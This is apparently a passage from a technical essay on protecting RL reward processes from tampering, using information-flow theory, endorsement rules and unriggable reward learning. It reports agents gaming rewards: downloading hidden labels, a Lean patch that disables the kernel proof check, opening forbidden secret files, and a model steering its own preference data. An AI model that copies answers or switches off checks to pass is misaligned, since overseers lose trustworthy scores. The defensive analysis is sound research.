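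Even a narrow submission can cause trouble, for example by including a setting that switches off part of the check. The reward code therefore also needs rules for endorsement, the deliberate, checked step that lets it use an untrusted value as a trusted one.

### Parameter tiles and the user's correction

The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld is a harder test because the designer wants the agent to affect the reward parameters in one way but not another. These parameters are part of the reward code and start out wrong. Suppose the agent takes one of three routes, each ending with a single diamond in the goal area.

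| Route | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Observed reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and both parameter tiles | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Steps once on the diamond tile | +1 | +1 | 1 |

Property A fails for every pair of these routes. It forbids stepping on the diamond tile, as the designer wants, but it also forbids the user's correction, because the agent's route determines whether that correction happens.

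Property B also fails if the submission is the contents of the goal area at each step, because the same diamond earns −1 on one route and 1 on the others. This happens even if the agent never touches a parameter tile. A tester could also miss the tampering by comparing the wrong pair of runs. Visiting the user and flipping the diamond tile give the same reward for one diamond, and the rewards differ only when the goal area contains rocks.

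A designer could make the correction independent of the agent. Suppose the user always resets the parameters after step 5, wherever the agent is, and walls surround the parameter tiles. The parameters still change during the episode, but they change the same way in every run, so Property A holds. However, the user can no longer respond to what the agent does, which is a serious loss for rewards that a system learns from human feedback.

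Making the user the only permitted intermediary would also block the parameter tiles, while still letting the user respond to the agent. But the agent could still avoid the user, which earns more reward on the board with one diamond and two rocks.

The remaining option is to change what the agent is trying to achieve. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and it is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The paper's agent maximises only those effects of its actions on the reward that do not pass through the delicate part. To judge an action, the agent uses the values that the delicate part would have had if the agent had taken a default action instead.

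In the gridworld, the default action determines which parameters the agent uses to judge its plans. Suppose the user is next to the agent and the default action is to step onto the user's tile. The agent then judges every plan with the corrected parameters. Flipping the diamond tile and gathering everything is worth 1 − 2 = −1, while gathering only the diamond is worth 1, so the agent gains nothing by tampering. If the default action did not visit the user, the agent would use the original, wrong parameters and gather rocks.

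Like other incentive methods, this one leaves the agent able to tamper, so it does not establish Property A. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their agent may still affect the delicate part as a side effect of pursuing something else. They think the method best suits systems that can withstand accidents but not deliberate attacks. The method may be the better choice where people need to keep correcting the reward.

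### Copied answers that pass every check

Both properties can also hold when the agent has plainly cheated. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Terminal-Bench 3 in which an agent must group a telecoms company's messy billing records by customer. The scoring program compares the submitted groups with hidden labels. One agent found the task's source repository on the public internet, downloaded the labels, converted them into the required format and submitted them. It passed ten tests and received a reward of 1.00. Another agent worked out the groups from the records and received the same reward.

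The agent that copied the answers changed neither the scoring program nor the labels, so it did not violate Property A. It affected the reward only through the file it was supposed to submit, so it did not violate Property B. Property B would have required an honest agent that submitted an identical file to receive the same reward. The file contains no evidence of how its author arrived at the groups.

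The missing condition is secrecy, which is noninterference in the other direction, where the hidden items must not affect what the agent sees. If the designer changes the hidden labels but keeps the agent's policy and the rest of the task the same, the agent's observations must stay the same until it submits. The condition must cover every copy of the labels. Hiding the test directory would not have helped here, because the labels were also available online.

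The two-run condition forbids access to the label file but lets the agent deduce the correct groups from the billing records, because swapping the file does not change those records. A definition based on what the agent could deduce would be wrong for this purpose, since deducing the groups is the agent's task.

The hidden items cannot stay fully secret once a submission is scored, because the score depends on them. A score out of ten has 11 possible values, so it reveals at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, but repeated submissions can reveal more. Suppose a task has ten yes-or-no questions and the agent may submit as often as it likes. It can submit any set of answers, then change one at a time and see whether the score rises or falls. Eleven submissions are enough to find all ten answers, even if the agent doesn't understand the questions. Training has a similar effect when it repeats the same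 tasks many times, because each reward carries a little information about the hidden tests into the policy. Designers can limit this by restricting the number of submissions or by using new tests.

Another response is to let the reward depend on how the agent did the work. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) computes rewards from a record of the agent's commands and network requests, which a program outside the agent's reach signs as they happen. In one task, the agent must replace a leaked credential without opening the files that hold other services' secrets. Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes, each time by searching the whole repository for the leaked credential. A grader that checked only the final state would have missed this. When Ghosh restated the rule at the relevant step of the instructions, the number fell to 0 of 24.

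Rewards of this kind violate Property B if the submission consists only of the finished files, because two runs can leave the same files and earn different rewards. The property holds again if the designer counts the signed record as part of the submission. The agent's actions determine what goes into this record, but the agent cannot falsify it. A record would not settle the billing case by itself, since someone would still have to recognise the downloaded files as the hidden labels. Preventing the agent from accessing the labels is simpler when possible.

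### The full list of conditions

A reward process that resists tampering and copying must meet five conditions. Their selection and wording below are derived from the cases above, but several parts have precedents. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists four things an agent might interfere with: the feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model uses, the code that implements it and the machine register that holds the reward. The code and the register correspond to the first and third conditions in the table, and the feedback and observations fall under the second.

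| Condition | Exact requirement | A failure that only this condition excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the reward code | The code is the same under all action sequences | The agent edits the scoring script to report ten passes |
| Integrity of the privileged inputs | The inputs are the same under all action sequences | The agent raises the time limit from 10 to 60 seconds, so a slow program passes |
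| Integrity of the stored score | The stored score always equals the value the reward code returned | The script returns 0.7, and a process the agent left running replaces it with 1.0 |
| One declared route | If two runs have the same submission, reward code and privileged inputs, the code returns the same value | The agent fills the disk, so the script cannot save a file and returns a default score |
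| Secrecy of the hidden items | Changing the hidden items changes nothing the agent observes before it submits | The agent downloads the labels and submits them |

The first two conditions together are Property A. The first four imply Property B, because two runs with the same submission also have the same reward code and privileged inputs. The code therefore returns the same value in both runs, and the system stores that value. The four conditions are stronger than Property B because they also require the stored score to come from the original code and inputs.

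Experiments by Atinafu and Cohen support treating secrecy and integrity separately. The researchers ran a scripted attack that tried both to alter the evaluation code and to read the test data during training, in 120 episodes per model for each of four set-ups. With no defences, both attacks always succeeded. Locking the evaluation code stopped all the tampering but none of the leaks, and blocking access to the test data did the reverse. Using both defences stopped both attacks. Because the attack was scripted, these results show what each defence blocks, not how often an agent would attempt either attack.

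Zheng and colleagues arrived at a similar list by grouping known failures according to the boundary each one crossed. Their separate conditions cover exposing hidden items, controlling the scoring process, passing undeclared material into it, and reading the reward from an untrusted source. They also require clean resets between runs.

Their list also requires that a crash or a timeout never count as a pass, which the five conditions in the table do not guarantee. Suppose the scoring script awards 1.0 whenever it crashes, and an agent submits a program that reliably crashes it. The script, the tests and the stored score are intact, the submission is the agent's only route of influence, and the agent has seen nothing hidden, so all five conditions hold even though the reward is wrong. The same is true of a script whose tests are too weak or one that rewards the wrong task. Everitt and colleagues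 acknowledge that their own methods also leave open how to specify a good reward function.

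## Letting the agent's work in through endorsement

Under Biba's strict integrity policy, trusted reward code may not read untrusted data, so it could never score a submission. Endorsement is a deliberate exception in which trusted code accepts an untrusted value and relabels it as trusted. In the coding example, this happens when the collector hands the agent's source files to the scoring script. Trusted code then builds and runs them. Everything else in the agent's workspace stays untrusted, and the reward code must not use it.

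Endorsement's counterpart for secrecy is declassification, the deliberate release of secret information. A scored task usually needs both, because it endorses the submission and then declassifies a score. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees weaker than noninterference that still restrict an attacker.

### Influence only through a named intermediary

Rushby's policies are intransitive. They would let the agent influence the collector and the collector influence the reward code, without letting the agent influence the reward code directly. The original purge function does not fit these policies, because it deletes all the agent's actions, including those whose effects the collector legitimately passed on.

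Haigh and Young replaced it with a purge that takes account of what happens after each action. Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2013) define this purge precisely in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*. Their definition amounts to working backwards through the sequence while keeping a set of parties, which at first contains only the observer. If the party that took an action may directly influence anyone in the set, the action stays and that party joins the set. Otherwise the action is deleted.

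Suppose four actions occur in this order: the agent's *write*, the collector's *collect*, the agent's *rewrite* and the reward code's *score*. The purge for the reward code works backwards and keeps *score*. It removes *rewrite*, because the agent may not influence the reward code directly and the collector does not act afterwards to pass the change on. It keeps *collect* and adds the collector to the set, so it also keeps *write*. The system is secure if, for every sequence, the reward code observes the same thing after the full sequence as after the purged one.

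For a reward channel, this means nothing the agent does after the last collection may affect the score. Eggert and colleagues show that an algorithm can check this for a finite-state system in polynomial time.

Van der Meyden found a flaw in the definition. Suppose two agents each have their own collector, and neither collector has information about which agent wrote first. A system can satisfy the definition even if that order reaches the reward code. If the first agent to finish earns a bonus, the order is a route to the reward that neither collector controls. Van der Meyden's stricter definition, TA-security, rules this out and is also checkable in polynomial time.

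Both versions still leave open what the collector may pass on, so a designer also needs conditions on the submitted values themselves.

### What the agent may know about the values it submits

Robust declassification lets a program release secrets only if an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give the example of a program that publishes u × s, where s is secret and u is an untrusted variable that starts at 0. An attacker who only watches sees 0, but one who sets u to 1 sees the secret.

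A score that the agent can see generally violates this condition. Suppose the hidden answer is 0, 1 or 2, and the agent learns whether its own answer was right. Submitting 0 does not distinguish a hidden 1 from a hidden 2, but submitting 1 does, so the agent can choose what the score reveals. In a password checker, the user's guess likewise affects what the result reveals. Languages that enforce robust declassification therefore require the program to endorse the guess before it can affect what the program releases.

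*Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) shows that unrestricted endorsement lets a program endorse a value as the attacker's own choice even when it was computed from a secret the attacker cannot see. This is called mauling, by analogy with cryptography. If a password checker treats the guess as secret, for example, faulty code elsewhere can pass it the real password as the guess, and an attacker who doesn't know the password gets in. The paper also describes a sealed-bid auction in which Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can submit "Alice's bid plus one", which wins at the lowest possible price.

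Their remedy is transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Nonmalleable information flow combines this with robust declassification.

The following grading example, derived here, is closely analogous to the auction. An agent cannot open the file of expected answers, but it leaves a link to that file in its workspace. The collector, which has wider permissions, follows the link and copies the answers into the submission. The agent gets full marks without having seen any of the answers. All five conditions in the previous section hold, because the agent altered no protected item and observed nothing hidden. Transparent endorsement fails, because the agent could not read the text that the collector endorsed. A designer can prevent this by extending the secrecy condition to require that the submission stay the same if the hidden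 items change and the agent's policy does not.

Cecchetti and colleagues' formal definition compares four runs, which combine each of two secrets with each of two attacker inputs. Under Kanniwadi and Myers' simpler definition, a program has a given property if, for every real attacker, some weaker attacker could have produced the same trusted outputs and leaked the same information. Each property corresponds to a different weaker attacker. The last column of the table applies their definitions to rewards.

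| Property | What the weaker attacker can do during the run | Consequence for a reward process |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Neither read nor change anything | The agent's work cannot affect the reward, and the agent learns nothing secret |
| Robust declassification | Read public data | The agent may see a score, but its work cannot affect it |
| Transparent endorsement | Supply values of its own | The agent's work can affect the reward, but the score may not tell it anything about the hidden tests |
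| Nonmalleable information flow | Read public data and supply values of its own | The agent's work can affect the reward, and the agent may see the score |

Only nonmalleable information flow allows everything that ordinary training needs.

Kanniwadi and Myers also define a small programming language with label checks. They prove that, for any program that passes the checks, every attack is equivalent to one by an attacker who only supplies values at endorsements and only reads values at declassifications. They verified the proof by computer. Someone reviewing reward code that passes the checks could therefore concentrate on those few places, which in the coding example are where the submission enters and where the score leaves.

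The theorem allows differences in whether a program finishes, so it does not cover a submission that hangs the scorer. The weaker attacker can also still supply any value at an endorsement.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built endorsement into the LLMbda calculus, a programming language for AI agents. Its programs can prompt a language model, fork or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. They address prompt injection, in which text that an agent was only supposed to read changes what it does. Every value in the language carries a label, which may include U for untrusted and S for secret.

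To endorse a value, a program names a target label. The result gets the label

pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of the target, secrecy of the value⟩

Here pc is the label of the decisions that led the program to this point, and ⊔ combines the marks on both sides. If a value marked U and S is endorsed with an empty target label, the result is marked only S. But if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement, pc contains U, so the result stays untrusted.

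The rule deliberately gives up the integrity guarantee for endorsed values, but Garby and colleagues prove that the secrecy guarantee still holds. If two starting situations differ only in their secrets, the public results have the same probabilities, except for differences that could come from runs that never finish. This is true whatever untrusted inputs an attacker chooses and whatever the program endorses. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

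A reward designer needs integrity, which the rule does not guarantee for programs that use endorsement. Suppose a program endorses the agent's statement that all tests passed and then stores a reward of 1.0. The theorem still applies, because no secret has leaked. Programs without endorsement do get an integrity guarantee, but then no trusted reward can depend on the submission. The theorem also holds with secrecy and integrity swapped, so that integrity survives any declassification. That version would let a reward process publish scores safely, but it would not help the process accept the agent's work.

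The two settings also differ in who is trusted to write endorsements. In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues tested, the language model writes a plan before it sees any outside data, and the plan may contain endorsements. In a reward process the agent is the untrusted party, so the designer has to write every endorsement.

In their experiments on simulated banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both runs involved the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment described in a file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the plan endorsed them. Without endorsement, the language blocks this attack. But in tests without attacks, removing endorsement reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The confidence intervals are wide, but some of these tasks are impossible without endorsement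 because they require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file.

A program can limit the risk by endorsing only values from a small set. If it reduces an untrusted email to one of n fixed categories before endorsing the result, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. This works well against injected text but does little to protect a reward. A pass-or-fail reward is a single bit, so an agent whose endorsed claim can only be "pass" or "fail" still controls the reward completely.

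### A Lean project that switched off its own proof check

Zheng and colleagues describe a run in which endorsement failed even though the scorer was isolated. The task, from Terminal-Bench 3, was to prove a theorem in Lean, where a program called the kernel makes the final check that a proof is valid. The agent submitted a patch to the project's source code, and an isolated verifier applied the patch and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the patch included a setting that turned off the kernel check, along with a supposed proof that the kernel would have rejected. The build succeeded and the agent received a reward of 1.00.

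The agent had also tried to edit a build cache, but it abandoned the attempt and the edit never reached the verifier. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failure to a permitted handoff whose contents were unrestricted, rather than to a verifier the agent could write to.

The formal criteria do not rule out this case. Property B holds, because the same patch would earn 1.00 however the agent produced it. Property A holds if the protected items are the scoring program and the installed copy of Lean, since neither changed. The agent's influence passed through the named intermediary, as intransitive noninterference requires. The agent could read everything it submitted, so the endorsement was transparent. Yet the reward of 1.00 showed only that the project had built, although it was supposed to show that the kernel had accepted a proof.

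The missing condition concerns the contents of the submission. The following version is derived here. Split the submission into the work itself, d, and any settings that affect how the checker treats it, k. If f is the function from submissions to rewards, it should satisfy

f(d, k) = f(d, k′) for all d, k and k′

In the Lean case, the same invalid proof fails with the kernel check on and earns 1.00 with it off, which violates the condition. The condition is noninterference applied within the submission. It is useful only if the designer can separate d from k, which is hard when source code can contain its own settings.

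Zheng and colleagues point out that rejecting patches that mention this setting would deal with only one symptom. In their analysis of possible attack routes, executable content stays marked as agent-controlled after a permitted handoff, until an explicit extraction or sanitisation rule handles it. Permission to deliver a file therefore doesn't include permission for trusted code to act on it.

### Four ways to make a submission safe to use

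The most restrictive remedy is to accept only inert data, meaning values that the reward code compares or measures but never executes. The file of customer groups in the billing task is an example. The file format matters because some formats can run code when loaded. Zheng and colleagues found verifiers that loaded submissions in such a format, which let the agent's code run during scoring.

Accepting only inert data works for classifications, forecasts and numerical answers, but it rules out most software tasks. In the coding example, the agent could submit the outputs for the ten hidden tests instead of a program, but it would need to see the test inputs. It could then work out the ten answers by hand, and the score would no longer show whether the repair works on other inputs.

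A designer can let in more of the agent's work by parsing the submission into a restricted format. A trusted parser reads the agent's file, keeps only the permitted constructs and builds a new object from them. A parser for simple Lean proofs might accept a list of standard proof steps and nothing that changes a setting. Honest work outside the format would score zero, such as a valid proof that defines its own notation or proof methods, or a software repair that needs a language feature the parser doesn't support. Each addition to the format allows more tasks but makes the parser, which is now part of the trusted code, harder to get right.

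Keeping checker configuration out of the submission is less restrictive. The scorer uses its own build settings and test-runner files and discards any that the agent supplies. This would stop the SWE-bench attack described earlier, in which a patch added a configuration file that overwrote the test results. Discarding only separate configuration files would not have been enough in the Lean case, because the setting was in the proof source. This remedy excludes tasks that consist of changing the configuration, such as repairing a broken build or moving a project to a new test runner. To reward those, the designer needs a second checker whose configuration the agent cannot change.

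The remaining option is to run submitted code in its own confined process, with no access to the expected answers, the scoring script or the stored score. The reward code sends the process an input and reads its output. In the task of taking every second letter of "abcdef", the submitted program returns a string and the reward code compares it with "ace". The reward code endorses only the string and the program stays untrusted, so the reward code only has to accept inert data.

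This allows most tasks that a scorer can judge from a program's outputs, but many existing tests call a program's internal functions or inspect its memory, so they have to run in the same process as the submitted code. Someone would have to rewrite these tests as exchanges of inputs and outputs, and drop any task whose tests cannot be rewritten. Speed is also harder to reward, because the scorer has to time the program from outside and cannot rely on the running time the program reports.

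Confinement also fails if the confined process produces the verdict. The Lean verifier was isolated, but the submitted source controlled the build whose success the verifier reported. A safer design would build the project in a confined process, take the finished proof as data, and check it in a separate kernel with the designer's settings. The agent could then use any notation and proof methods, because the kernel would receive only the finished proof. The designer would also have to fix the theorem statement and the permitted axioms outside the submission, since otherwise the agent could prove something easier or assume the answer.

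## Reward functions that are learned or updated while the agent acts

Many reward functions cannot stay fixed throughout training, as a set of hidden tests can, because a system learns them from ratings, demonstrations or corrections that people supply while the agent acts. Property A would forbid most of this learning, since what people teach usually depends on what the agent has done. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two conditions that let a reward function change but limit how far the agent can steer it. These conditions seem to be the closest published analogue of noninterference for rewards.

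### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

The agent acts n times and receives an observation after each action, producing a complete history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. An environment μ determines the probability of each observation given the actions and observations so far. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior probability distribution ξ over the candidate environments. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. A reward-learning process ρ assigns each reward function a probability P(R | h, ρ) given the complete history.

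The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone and, for every R and h,

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The right-hand side is ordinary Bayesian inference. The environment determines which reward function is correct, and the history is only evidence about the environment. The agent can still affect how much it learns, because its estimate stays vague if it never asks anybody. Uninfluenceability allows this because it protects only the correct reward function, not the agent's estimate of it. Strict noninterference would forbid it if the designer counted the estimate as a trusted output.

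The other condition uses the expected reward function after a history, which is the average of all the reward functions weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

The process is unriggable if, from every partial history g, the following sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) × e(h)

If a reward-learning process is unriggable, the agent cannot expect any action to push the average reward function in a particular direction. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can make the evidence favour one environment on average, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

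### A child asks a parent about careers

Armstrong and colleagues imagine a child choosing between banking and medicine. The banker reward function, R_B, gives 10, and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1, because success in banking comes more easily. The child asks one parent, gets a definite answer, and adopts it. Every row below uses this same learning rule, and only the child's prior differs.

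| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate fair coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | riggable |

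If the parents agree, the world has already settled the right career, and asking either parent reveals it.

If the answers are independent, there are four possible worlds, BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer (banker or doctor) and the second is the father's. Suppose some η produces the child's learning rule. When the mother says banker, BB and BD remain equally likely and the child is certain of banking. η's probabilities for banking in those worlds must therefore average 1, so η gives banking probability 1 in BD. When the father says doctor, BD and DD remain, and the same reasoning gives medicine probability 1 in BD. These results contradict each other, so no such η exists and the process is influenceable. In BD, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides its career, although the child doesn't know it is in BD.

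A child who knows that the parents disagree can ask the parent whose answer will bring more reward, and will do so even if asking that parent lowers the reward somewhat. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father is better under either reward function, giving 10 rather than 9 for a banker and 1 rather than 0 for a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if the process is unriggable, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

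### Reversing a coin toss

Unriggability can also permit serious manipulation. In another of their examples, an agent plays chess after a coin toss. On heads it plays white and receives R_W, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails it plays black and receives R_B = 1 − R_W. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides.

| Agent's action | Heads, agent plays white | Tails, agent plays black | Chance of R_W |
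|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | R_W: it must win | R_B: it must win or draw | 1/2 |
| Swaps | R_B: it must lose or draw | R_W: it must lose | 1/2 |

Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. If it would win half its games when playing honestly and draw none, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.5 to almost 1. Although the agent has reversed the task, the process is unriggable because each reward function has probability 1/2 after either action.

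A test that compares only how often each reward function occurs will miss this. Even probabilistic noninterference holds if the reward function is the only trusted output. The test must either hold the coin toss fixed or compare the joint distribution of the toss and the reward function. With the toss fixed at heads, the agent gets R_W after one action and R_B after the other, which violates Property A. In the joint distribution, the pair "heads and R_W" has probability 1/2 if the agent does nothing and 0 if it swaps. The example of the child with independent parents also fails this test, because in BD the reward function depends on whom the child asks.

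Ryan Carey suggested a medical analogy for the distinction in a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. Uninfluenceability is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient, while unriggability is like one whose average effect is zero, though it may cure some patients and harm as many others.

Armstrong and colleagues do prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that predicts the same observations and has the same expected reward function after every history. The condition is that the set of possible environments be large enough, and the set of all deterministic environments always is. For the independent parents, their substitute process uses these reward functions:

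- in BB, (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D;
- in DD, (3/2)R_D − (1/2)R_B;
- in BD and DB, (1/2)R_B + (1/2)R_D.

If the mother says "banker", the substitute's reward functions for BB and BD average to R_B, as required. But in BB the substitute subtracts half the doctor's reward, even though both parents said "banker". The theorem guarantees that the substitute preserves the averages, but not the individual reward functions. The substitute also preserves the value of every policy, so losing on purpose is still optimal under the uninfluenceable version of the chess process, which shows that a reward function can be wrong even when the agent can't influence it.

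### Asking what people would have said

A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function that it would have produced under a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If the designer tells the agent to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the designer asks for the function that the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note gains it nothing. The note says nothing about what people would otherwise have written. With π₀ as the default policy, the rule is

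P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The agent's actual policy does not appear in the formula.

They tested this on a small gridworld version of the career example, using Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. The money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step costs 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody uses the average of the two reward functions. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows average rewards measured by that answer.

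| What the agent expects | Ordinary learner | Correct reward | Counterfactual learner | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
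| The parents agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary learner does badly because it avoids a correction it could predict. It calculates the value of not asking as 10/2 − 0.1 = 4.9.

The counterfactual method requires the designer to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

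### A language model that shapes its own preference data

Ordinary training on human preferences can be riggable in this way. A language model writes several responses, raters choose the ones they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those choices. Training then optimises the language model for the reward model's scores. The language model's outputs therefore determine which comparisons the raters see.

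In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model that exploits this. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 rated the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred response mentioned "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse occurred in 0.1%. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

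When two responses had similar content, the rater, GPT-4.1, chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. But the reward model was trained only on which responses won, and it gave the response with the keyword a higher score in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to 100%, though nobody had altered the rater or the code. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to link quality with the keyword, so the experiment demonstrates a weakness in the method, not a tendency of ordinary models.

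One response is to collect feedback that does not depend on the agent's chosen action, as in decoupled approval. But a reward model beyond the agent's influence would not have been enough here. Hahm and colleagues also generated several responses at a time and kept the one that an independent, unbiased reward model scored highest. The keyword still became more common as they generated more responses at a time, because the good responses contained it. The effect disappeared only when responses with and without the keyword were about equally good.

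### Ability and incentive in a causal diagram

Uninfluenceable learning removes the agent's ability to change which reward function is correct. A designer can instead leave that ability in place and remove any benefit from using it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this difference precisely using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of arrows without loops. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the quantities it maximises, and circles everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, while an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when making it.

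Let D be the decision, U the utility and ε all the randomness outside the agent. Write X_d(ε) for the value that a variable X takes if the agent chooses d. The agent has no ability to affect X if

X_d(ε) = X(ε) for every d and every ε

This is the comparison in Property A, applied to one variable. The equation always holds if the diagram has no chain of arrows from D to X.

An incentive requires more. Let U′ be the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else followed the agent's actual choice. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

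E[U′ | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where o is what the agent observes before deciding. In other words, the agent's effect on X makes a difference to its utility. The paper proves that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when it contains a chain D → … → X → … → U. Isolation cuts this chain before X. Incentive design cuts it after X, so the agent can still change X but gains nothing through it.

Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making users more predictable. The redesigned system earns reward for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. Its posts can still change opinions, but doing so no longer raises its reward. This works only if the model accurately predicts what the user would have clicked with their original preferences.

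The path-specific objective of Farquhar and colleagues follows the same approach. *Agent Incentives* states that its definition excludes side effects. Even if every optimal policy altered X in the same way for unrelated reasons, the diagram would still contain no incentive to control X. A diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and the designer has to draw the arrows correctly.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

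In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to study agents whose reward parameters Θ can change. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, so whatever parameters are in force later will score each later state. Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, replaces that sum with

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

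where m is the last step. The agent therefore scores all its plans with today's parameters.

If the parameters later change, the agent will switch to a new plan. The method has two variants, based on whether the agent accounts for this time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will be based on the later parameters, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will keep using the current ones.

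The two variants differ in the gridworld with one diamond and two rocks. The reward parameters start at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Under these parameters, gathering the rocks is worth 2 per step, while flipping the diamond tile and gathering everything is worth −1 + 2 = 1, so neither variant gains by flipping the tile. But the TI-considering agent foresees that visiting the user would lead it to gather the diamond, which is worth −1 under the current parameters. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks.

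The TI-ignoring agent does not foresee this change, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. On the paper's board, its direct route crosses the user's tile, which corrects the parameters, and it then gathers diamonds as intended. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would gather rocks.

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues stress that real systems may not fully satisfy them.

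- Assumption 1, private: the parameters do not directly affect the rest of the world. If other agents could read them, an agent might change them to show that it intends to cooperate.
- Assumption 2, uninformative: the parameters reveal nothing about how the world will behave. Otherwise an agent might alter its reward function to learn something from the user's reaction.
- Assumption 3, state-based: the reward for a state does not depend on the parameters in force at that time. A function that paid a bonus whenever the tiles read +1 would give the agent a reason to flip them.

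Under all three assumptions, the only incentive a TI-considering agent can have towards its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, and this holds under Assumptions 1 and 3 alone.

The TI-considering variant suits a reward function that is already right and needs protection from accidents, while the TI-ignoring variant is preferable when people expect to correct the function later. The training algorithm may also determine which variant results. Some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available next action, may produce TI-ignoring ones. Neither variant stops an agent from feeding false observations to a reward function it has not altered.

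### Preparing for a correction

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but cannot plan for them. It might use up something now that will have value under a later reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe two agents that can anticipate corrections but gain nothing by steering them. They call both agents "uninfluenceable", but they explain the word as meaning that the agent's actions don't change the expected output of learning, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable".

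A direct-learning agent treats the intended parameters Θ⋆ as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about them. In the gridworld, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore a source it knew to be unreliable. But the agent never observes Θ⋆, so the designer has to specify how feedback relates to it. If the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as noise.

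A counterfactual agent uses the parameters that would have resulted from a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. If it has already learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that the user would have chosen to reward diamonds, and it gathers them. Designers don't have to specify how feedback relates to Θ⋆, but the agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the user objects because the agent has started to block a doorway, the objection may not count, since the agent would never have blocked the doorway under the safe policy.

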